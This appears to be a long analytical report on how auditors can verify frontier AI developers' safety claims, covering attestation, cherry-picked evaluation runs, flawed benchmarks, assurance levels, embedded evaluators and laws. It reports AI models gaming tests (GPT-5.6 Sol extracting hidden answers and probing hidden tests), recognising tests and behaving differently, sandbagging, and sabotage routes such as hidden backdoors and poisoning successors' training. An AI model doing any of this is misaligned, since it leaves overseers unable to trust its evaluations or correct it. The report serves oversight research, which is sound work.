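The auditor can search the committed dataset for hazardous documents, which is far better than reading some at random. If the auditor read 300 random documents and found none hazardous, that would rule out only a hazardous share above about 1%, or 4 million documents here.

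The developer could run the filter in a secure enclave, much as LAMINATOR attests to properties of a dataset, or let the auditor rerun it. Either would take far less work than checking the training. The auditor could then read some of the 12,000 removed documents and some that the filter only just let through. The attestation would be just as valid if the filter had missed a lot, as filters did with the reworded test questions described earlier.

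The training proof connects the filtered data to the model, but it could miss extra data that the developer hid. The 12,000 documents contain about 12 million tokens, less than three steps' worth in OPEN-1B's run. Suppose the developer secretly trained on them during three of the 85,000 steps. An auditor who replayed 1,000 random steps, which would take one H100 about ten days, would have a 3.5% chance of picking one of the three. Choi and colleagues' checks might do no better, because the same documents would add about 2.4% to one of their segments, half the smallest amount they tested.

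Only a proof or replay of every step would rule this out, and it would have to start at the true beginning of training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that first trains on its own private data and then continues on an approved collection. A record of the second stage would be genuine but would leave out the first. Choi and colleagues propose deriving the initial weights from a public rule, which closes this gap if the record goes back to those weights.

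The record also has to continue up to release, because the developer could use the removed documents in the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that typically follows a frontier model's first, general stage of training. OPEN-1B's record covers only the general stage, ReplayAudit covers LoRA fine-tuning, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning. Secure hardware could in principle attest to every stage, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as generally unsuitable for large-scale training.

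A developer may misreport its training by mistake. For example, one team might filter the main dataset while another fine-tunes the model on an older, unfiltered copy. Committed datasets and signed records for every stage would make that mistake easy to catch, because the digests wouldn't match.

Even a complete and exact record couldn't guarantee that the model lacks the removed knowledge. The filtered collection might include text written by another AI model that had learned from the 12,000 documents, or harmless-looking papers from which a capable model could work out the same methods. The auditor would still have to test the model to find out whether it can help someone grow a virus.

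## How can a set of genuine records still mislead?

Readers could get a false picture of a model even if every method described so far worked perfectly. Suppose the signatures are genuine, nobody has broken into the enclave, the released weights match H(W), and the model really did give 8 harmful answers to 500 prompts. The developer may still have left out other runs, the test may be a poor one, or the model may behave differently outside tests.

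### The lowest of 20 runs

Take a model that gives harmful answers 3% of the time. On 500 prompts it averages 15 harmful answers, but the count changes from run to run. If each of n prompts has the same chance p of a harmful answer, the standard deviation is

√(n·p·(1 − p)) = √(500 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 3.8

Only about 1 run in 28 gives a count of 8 or lower. But if the developer runs the test 20 times, the lowest count will be about 8 on average. The developer can sign and publish only the run with the lowest count. The published rate of 1.6% is about half the true rate, even though every field in the record is correct.

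Selection also weakens a limit that the developer set in advance, such as the maximum of 10 harmful answers in the test plan from 1 March:

| Number of runs | Chance that at least one has 8 or fewer harmful answers | Chance that at least one has 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 51% | 91% |
| 100 | 97% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are based on all prompts being equally risky. If the same 15 prompts always led to harmful answers and the other 485 never did, every run would count 15 harmful answers and the developer would gain nothing by repeating the test. Real tests probably fall in between. But the developer can also try different training snapshots, system prompts, temperatures and graders, and each combination is another chance of a low count.

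A team can publish misleading records without intending to deceive anyone. It might rerun a test because a job crashed or the harness had a bug, and stop when the result looks right. If it ran the test 20 times, with 500 answers per run, and published every run instead of only the one that looked right, readers would have 10,000 answers, about 300 of them harmful. They could then estimate the rate of harmful answers at 3%, give or take about a third of a percentage point.

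### 27 private versions of one model

Companies have selected results in this way on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for vision.

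To measure the advantage, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably due to chance, but a company could have kept the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

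Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Their simulations don't settle the question either, because the paper gives the benefit as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The researchers disclose that eight of the 13 also worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

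The leaderboard measures popularity, not safety, but it shows how genuine votes can produce a misleading score. The researchers want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The site could enforce both rules because all the votes pass through it. When a developer tests its own model, the results don't all pass through an outsider who could enforce similar rules.

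### Counting every run

One remedy is for the secure enclave to number each run and sign the number with the score, so a reader who sees "run 17" knows to ask about the other 16. The enclave must then keep a count of earlier runs, but Schnabl and colleagues want enclaves to keep nothing between audits, so that no traces of the prompts remain. The count would therefore have to be stored elsewhere, such as in a transparency log. Otherwise, the developer could reset it to 1 by restarting the enclave or using a second machine.

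*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes K-Veritas, a working system for counting runs. A researcher starts an experiment through the program, which records what happens and sends a digest to an outside service, which signs it. The service also registers every run, including those that fail or that the researcher interrupts. The final report gives the number of runs that took place and the number the researcher kept.

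K-Veritas registers a run when it ends, but the researcher can watch the output before then. A researcher who saw harmful answers mounting might be able to disconnect the machine before it reported the run. Keita and Homan set a stricter rule for AI agents, that no recorded action can take effect until its log entry exists. A safety test could follow the same rule if the harness received the prompts only after the log had confirmed the start of the run.

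Developers can also register their runs in advance as part of a test plan. If the plan allows one run and the log shows three, the developer needs to explain the extra two. But Keita and Homan point out that a plan doesn't tie the reported numbers to what the developer ran. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls registering plans in advance "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, encourages it. To get full credit, a model report has to state whether the developer registered in advance which results would change its conclusions.

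A registered plan doesn't rule out that someone ran the test privately before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a test for unreleased models. The researchers fixed their protocol on 25 March 2026, then applied it to six models that four companies released later. This works for outsiders, but a developer has its own model before anyone else does and could still test it before registering a plan.

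A third remedy is to send all evaluations through a single gateway, a logged system that controls access to the weights. This would catch runs that a team forgot to mention, but not runs on copies of the weights that a developer had moved to other machines. Such copying would also defeat the counter and the registered plan. Keita and Homan acknowledge that their system misses runs made entirely outside it, and *MemStrata* (2026), which presents a memory system for language models, gives a similar warning about its own signed test records.

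Making private runs useless may be more effective. If an outside evaluator keeps the prompts secret, as in a double-blind evaluation, the developer can't rehearse with them, and the evaluator knows how many times it has sent them. An auditor can also choose the seed for the model's random choices after the developer has committed to H(W). Repeated runs with that seed would give nearly the same answers, so the developer would have little to choose from. The developer could still try several snapshots on similar prompts and submit the one that did best. That would be fair if it released the same snapshot, because the evaluator's new prompts would give an unbiased score for it.

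A company may also be able to keep an outside tester's findings out of the published report. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

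### Correct scores from a broken test

Even if the records include every run, the test may be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix faults in real software, and hidden tests check each fix. Developers widely used it to report coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

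In one case, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the fault with a function of any other name would fail. Another description covered one fault, but the tests checked for three. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a model that solved all the others would have scored only about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. Some models had also seen solutions during training, which raised their scores.

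OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and software engineers found 249 in a separate review. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. Even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 others, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks.

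If a developer cites a low coding score as evidence that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, an overly strict test that rejects correct fixes makes the model look safer than it is. A signed record or a zero-knowledge proof of the score would still be valid, because the harness did mark those fixes as wrong. The digest H(E) would at least identify the version of the test, so readers could find every affected score once somebody discovered the flaw.

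### One set of attempts, three time horizons

A good test can give very different results depending on how the evaluator scores it. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. In a June 2026 evaluation, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

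METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An enclave could have attested to all three calculations, but METR doesn't consider any of the results robust. The methods measure somewhat different things, since a model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating also left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

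METR still concluded that the model was not capable of fully automating AI research, based on the general trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion may well be right, but a signed record of the time-horizon test wouldn't cover METR's judgement or OpenAI's scores.

### Tests that don't bring out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. A test with weak elicitation might give the model too little time, no tools, or badly worded instructions. The score is accurate for those conditions but is weak evidence of what a determined user could achieve.

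*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this from research on whether models can tell tests from real use. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions to measure this ability because the questions worked well with GPT-4.1. With some other models, the same questions lowered the measured ability by up to 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing questions separately for each model gave better results.

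A developer has more reason to elicit strong performance on a coding benchmark that will attract customers than on a test of whether its model can help make a virus. If an attested record included the test settings, it would show that the developer had allowed one attempt and no web search, but not what the model would have scored with 50 attempts and a browser. To help METR avoid this problem, OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and a guide to OpenAI's own coding software.

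Elicitation also matters for harmful answers, because people who want one can keep trying. If a prompt has a 1.6% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, someone who sends it 20 times has about a 28% chance of getting at least one. Rewording the request might raise that chance further. The rate of 8 in 500 would still be correct, but only for people who ask once.

### Models that recognise tests

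A model may treat tests differently from real use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations, and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random test transcript was rated more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. But the researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often models think about whether they are being tested when nobody asks, or whether they act on it.

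Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test, though how often depends on the model and the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of about 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment tests, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests. Both results are lower bounds on how often models recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

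The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Anthropic weakened the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being in a test. The model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, according to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean that the model behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. But Anthropic offers another explanation, that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse, including in real conversations.

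*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises an experiment in which other researchers edited models' written reasoning. Adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often the models acted covertly. In another experiment, on openly available models, such edits had little or no effect on the answers. The results may differ because of the models or the behaviours measured. They don't show that recognising a test is harmless, since recognition could affect a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning.

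Some evaluators have already withheld results because a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to an extract published by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). The tests were designed to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment for the same reason. In these cases, publishing every result without an explanation might have misled readers more than leaving some out.

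Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites evidence that models can do this selectively when told to, and that some have done it without being told. Methods for detecting it are still underdeveloped. One idea comes from psychologists' tests for faked impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a test with four choices per question should get about 25% right, so a score far below that suggests they know the answers and are avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to do badly, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, which this check would miss.

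### Why attestation can't detect this

If a model has learned to behave better in tests, that tendency is in its weights, so the tested model and the released model have the same H(W). The 500 answers are genuine, and an attestation or zero-knowledge proof of them is valid, but they are a poor guide to how the model answers people outside the test.

An auditor who reads the attested code can find a filter that makes answers safer only during tests. The model itself may also tend to answer more safely during tests, but nobody can yet read its weights the way an auditor reads code, and the developer may not know that the tendency exists.

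Auditors therefore need other kinds of evidence. They could make tests look more like ordinary use. They could also repeat Anthropic's experiment of weakening the model's sense that it is being tested, though this requires access to the model's internal workings. Or they could compare the test answers with a logged sample of answers to customers. If the model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the test prompts but 5% of similar customer requests, that would be a warning sign. Attestation could help show that these experiments and logs were genuine, but people would still have to design the experiments and decide which requests were similar enough to compare.

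A clean result can be worrying. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR says that if future models showed far fewer faults, it could become more concerned that they had learned to hide them. It doesn't think a traditional pre-release test could settle whether they had.

### From "the test ran" to "the model is safe"

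Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a sound record. Keita and Homan want conferences to put a visible badge on papers with verified results. If a system card had a similar badge beside "8 of 500", many readers would probably take it as an endorsement of the model. The name SWE-bench Verified can mislead readers in the same way. "Verified" meant three experts had reviewed each problem, but many problems were still flawed.

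Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which people judge a whole system or company by testing one part of it. A model might do well on the 500 prompts while the company that runs it has poor security or ignores reports of misuse. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* warns that if a funding agency's scoring rules are unfair, attestation proves only that the agency applied them consistently, a warning much like the one that came with Proof-of-Guardrail.

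Supporters of attestation mostly accept these limits and argue that narrow facts are still worth having. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* argues that attestation turns part of a hidden process into a record that outsiders can check. Keita and Homan add that it makes cheating harder, because under their system a cheater would have to run a real computation or tamper with the operating system. They want reviewers to treat the attestation as one piece of evidence, so they could accept a paper without one or reject a paper that has one.

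This is a good reply as long as nobody claims the records show more than this. With attested records and access to the answers, outsiders no longer have to take the developer's word for the count. They can concentrate on whether the prompts were suitable, whether the grader was right, and whether any runs are missing. They can also rescore the test if opinions change about how to score it. METR could report three time horizons because it had the model's attempts and could see which ones involved cheating. The risk is that developers will favour tests that are easy to attest, such as multiple-choice questions, over longer and messier tests that reveal more about what a model might do.

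## What can an auditor confirm, and what do audits and laws now require?

A processor can sign a count of 8 harmful answers, but it can't sign a record of how hard people looked for dangers the test missed, or of why a manager accepted that number. An auditor has to check those claims by reading documents and talking to staff. How much the auditor can confirm depends on what the developer lets them see, how long they have, and whether the auditor considers that the developer may be lying.

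### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers of an audit how far to rely on it:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Technical checks | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
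| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and test logs, safety documents, decision records, staff from several teams | Rerunning some of the developer's tests; comparing the audited model with the deployed one | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any system, process or decision | Cryptographic records of training and computation; continuous automated monitoring | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion; tampered hardware |
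| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus short-notice inspections of buildings | Hardware attestation; tamper-evident logs; taking sample chips apart | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In the invented example, an AAL-1 auditor could write their own harmful prompts and send them to the model, but would mostly have to trust the developer's account of how it got 8 in 500. An AAL-2 auditor could rerun the 500 prompts and read the release checklist. That should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes the developer isn't actively deceiving them.

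An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 auditors assume that a rich and motivated company will take every chance to cheat. This level is based partly on ideas from arms control, and the researchers think it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

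Most of the cryptography and secure hardware appears only at the top two levels. This makes sense for expensive methods, but a digest takes almost no effort to compute, and an AAL-1 auditor could at least publish H(W) to show readers which model they tested. AAL-1 auditors also receive "attestations about training processes", but here the word means written statements from the company, with no hardware behind them.

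The inspections at AAL-4 matter because the physical attacks on secure enclaves described earlier use a device to steal a signing key, and only someone who visits the data centre has a chance of finding that device.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

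They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important condition changes, such as a filter or the tools a model can use. If the audit listed the digests of the weights, system prompt and filters, a changed digest would show that the finding no longer applied.

### How developers describe outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out how the forum's members, which are frontier AI companies, use outside assessors. It sorts assessments by purpose instead of by how much confidence they give:

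- **Confirmation:** the assessor checks the developer's own work, for example by rerunning the 500 prompts.
- **Robustness:** the assessor uses different methods, such as new prompts or attempts to get past the safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor adds skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as a virologist to design a test.

An assessor can confirm a developer's safety work in several ways. In a replication, they repeat the test. In a methodology review, they check whether the test measures the right thing, such as whether questions about pathogens test the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. In a holistic review, they examine the developer's argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe to release.

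The forum reports that replication often reveals subtle but important problems, such as coding errors, biased scoring, or results that depend on the temperature setting. But replication requires a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the forum says these are often hard to get. A provenance record could at least let the assessor confirm before starting that the model, prompts, and scoring rules matched the originals.

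The two accounts differ most on who controls the assessment. In the forum's account, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and outside assessments complement but don't replace internal safety work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen an audit when they find something worrying. An assessment on the forum's terms can still be rigorous, but an outsider should check who decided what it would examine.

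### Checking work that people did

Suppose the system card also states that 20 specialists spent 400 hours red-teaming the model, or trying to make it do something dangerous, and that the head of safety approved the release after seeing the results. No enclave can attest to either claim, so an auditor would have to combine evidence from several sources.

To check the 400 hours, the auditor could start with the logs of the specialists' accounts. If these show only 240 hours of activity, the specialists may have spent the other 160 reading and planning, or somebody may have padded the number. Contracts and payment records would help show which. The auditor could then ask a few of the specialists what they tried, what they reported, and what the developer did about it. Their backgrounds also matter, because 400 hours of work by people who know nothing about viruses would be poor evidence that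 the model can't help someone make one. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to have expertise in the risk they are testing.

Signed records can establish whether the release was approved before or after the test. The test in the example took place on 3 March at 14:00. If the head of safety signed the approval at 11:00 that morning, she approved the release before the results existed. If she signed the next day, she approved it after the test, but her signature doesn't show that she read the results. The auditor could ask her which results worried her most, and ask her colleagues whether anyone wanted to delay the release.

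To check whether the release followed the company's policy, the auditor needs the policy in force at the time. They would also read the minutes, the release checklist and any exceptions that managers granted. Brundage and colleagues recommend interviewing staff in different parts of the company to compare what the policy prescribes with what people do. They add that an auditor should know who writes a company's documents and what incentives those people have, to help judge how far to believe the documents.

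Raw logs are harder to slant than documents, but there can be too many to read. In the summer of 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Because they had so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

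Signed logs would have proved that the investigators' records were genuine, but wouldn't have helped the investigators read them faster. An auditor who relies on AI to read logs also needs to test how often the AI misses incidents, for example by hiding a few known ones among the files.

### METR's review of a sabotage report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which it defined as misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covered nine ways this might happen, such as a model hiding a backdoor in code or poisoning its successors' training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an outsider could check.

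Anthropic gave METR several confidential documents:

- the full report, without redactions
- a draft review of it by one of Anthropic's own teams
- samples of data from earlier alignment tests
- the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds for autonomy

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, then followed up in writing and in interviews. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, how much more computation had gone into the newer models, and what Anthropic had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early snapshots. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it.

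METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need to write down simple misaligned reasoning, so the report's tests could miss it. METR also thought that a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, might let the model complete hour-long software tasks reliably. It didn't think this would create a serious sabotage risk, because such a set-up would be impractical and hour-long tasks are far from what sabotage would require.

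METR's review changed Anthropic's report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic dealt with some of the earlier issues by revising its text, and some of the final issues were new. METR also persuaded Anthropic to publish more about how the redacted passages supported its conclusions. METR judged the remaining redactions reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked all of them, which readers couldn't have checked.

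However, METR depended on Anthropic for all the confidential evidence. It had measured the time horizons of Claude models in earlier work, but it had to judge matters such as the amount of training computation from what Anthropic's staff told it. METR was also unable to publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. The review is good evidence that Anthropic's argument is coherent, but weaker evidence that every fact in it is true. Technical methods could support some of those facts. For example, a signed record of the tests of Anthropic's monitoring would have let METR check the results itself.

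METR has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale. For a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received the full text, including five passages redacted from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the same period, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to that report's conclusions.

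### Evaluators inside the company

Document reviews usually begin after the developer has done the work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before release, so a test of the final model couldn't have caught it. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

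Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. By the end of November both companies had started, but on quite different terms.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space, and access to internal systems similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

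METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they hide. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this arrangement as the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

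OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific task:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight.
- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
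- **METR** is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, is analysing them during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

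Critics quickly pointed out that this was less than Altman had promised. Apollo Research's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

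Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

These restrictions matter most for claims that only people can confirm. An assessor who can interview only approved staff can learn a lot about how a test works, but is less likely to meet an engineer who thought the release was a mistake. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers can at least tell whether it found no problem or wasn't allowed to look.

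Another concern is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group, for the evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors for audits at AAL-3 and above.

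Evaluators with deep access also become targets for spies and thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Breaking into an evaluator with access to unreleased models could do far more harm. That is a reason to have evaluators run tests in secure enclaves, even when the developer trusts the evaluators.

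Embedded evaluators and technical attestation can support each other. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators organise their work around specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. With signed records, they could check the claims about computations quickly and spend more of a six-week visit on the claims about people. They could also look for what the records leave out, such as a test a team ran on a spare copy of the weights.

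### What supports each claim

The table below goes through the claims in the invented example, starting with the ones that computers can check:

| Claim | Best available evidence | Shown at frontier scale? | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| This test ran on these weights | An attested run in a secure enclave, or a zero-knowledge proof | Partly. Google's attested pilot used a model that fits on one GPU. Proofs reach 400 billion parameters but only 1,024 tokens. | For an enclave, the chip maker and the machine's guards; for a proof, that the rounded model behaves like the original |
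| The count of 8 is right | An auditor rescores the logged answers | Yes, when an evaluator has the answers, as METR did in its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The grader's idea of what is harmful |
| The developer left out no runs | An outside log registers each run before it starts, or an outsider keeps the prompts secret | Only the secret prompts, in Google's pilot | That nobody tested a copy of the weights elsewhere |
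| The released model is the tested one | Signed answers, or recomputation of a random sample | Anthropic reports a working prototype but no error rates | That the log is complete and the filters are the same |
| The developer removed hazardous documents before training | A committed dataset and a replay of the training | No. Gensyn's replayable model has 1.61 billion parameters. | Later stages of training, and small amounts of hidden data |
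| Specialists spent 400 hours red-teaming | Account logs, payment records and interviews | Needs no new technology | How skilled they were and how hard they tried |
| The head of safety saw the results before approving release | Signed, logged results and approval, plus an interview | Needs no new technology | Whether she understood the results or felt under pressure |
| The release decision followed the policy | Decision records, interviews, and a rerun of the tests behind the decision | Brundage and colleagues expected this kind of audit to be feasible by mid-2026 | Conversations that nobody wrote down, and decisions the auditor didn't sample |
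| The remaining risk is low | An outside review of the developer's whole argument | Yes, in METR's reviews | The developer's answers and the reviewers' judgement |

The claims near the bottom of the table matter more to the public, and confirming them depends more on access than on cryptography. A developer could fully attest to the claim in the first row and still refuse to let anyone see its decision records.

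### What laws and pledges ask for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but as enacted it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor or to back their test results with technical attestation.

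The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for companies that sign it. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a model report that explains its risk assessment and why it considers the risk acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The code doesn't specify how a company should prove that its reported results are genuine, so an ordinary document is enough.

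Companies can meet both sets of rules with much the same paperwork. OpenAI says it wrote a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53, the EU code and other laws, though a regulator might disagree that it does.

The rules also differ in which risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues compare the EU code with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. They find that all three fully cover information security. The EU code also fully covers deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the two state laws cover these only partly. The EU code partly covers social harms such as addiction to AI, which the state laws leave out.

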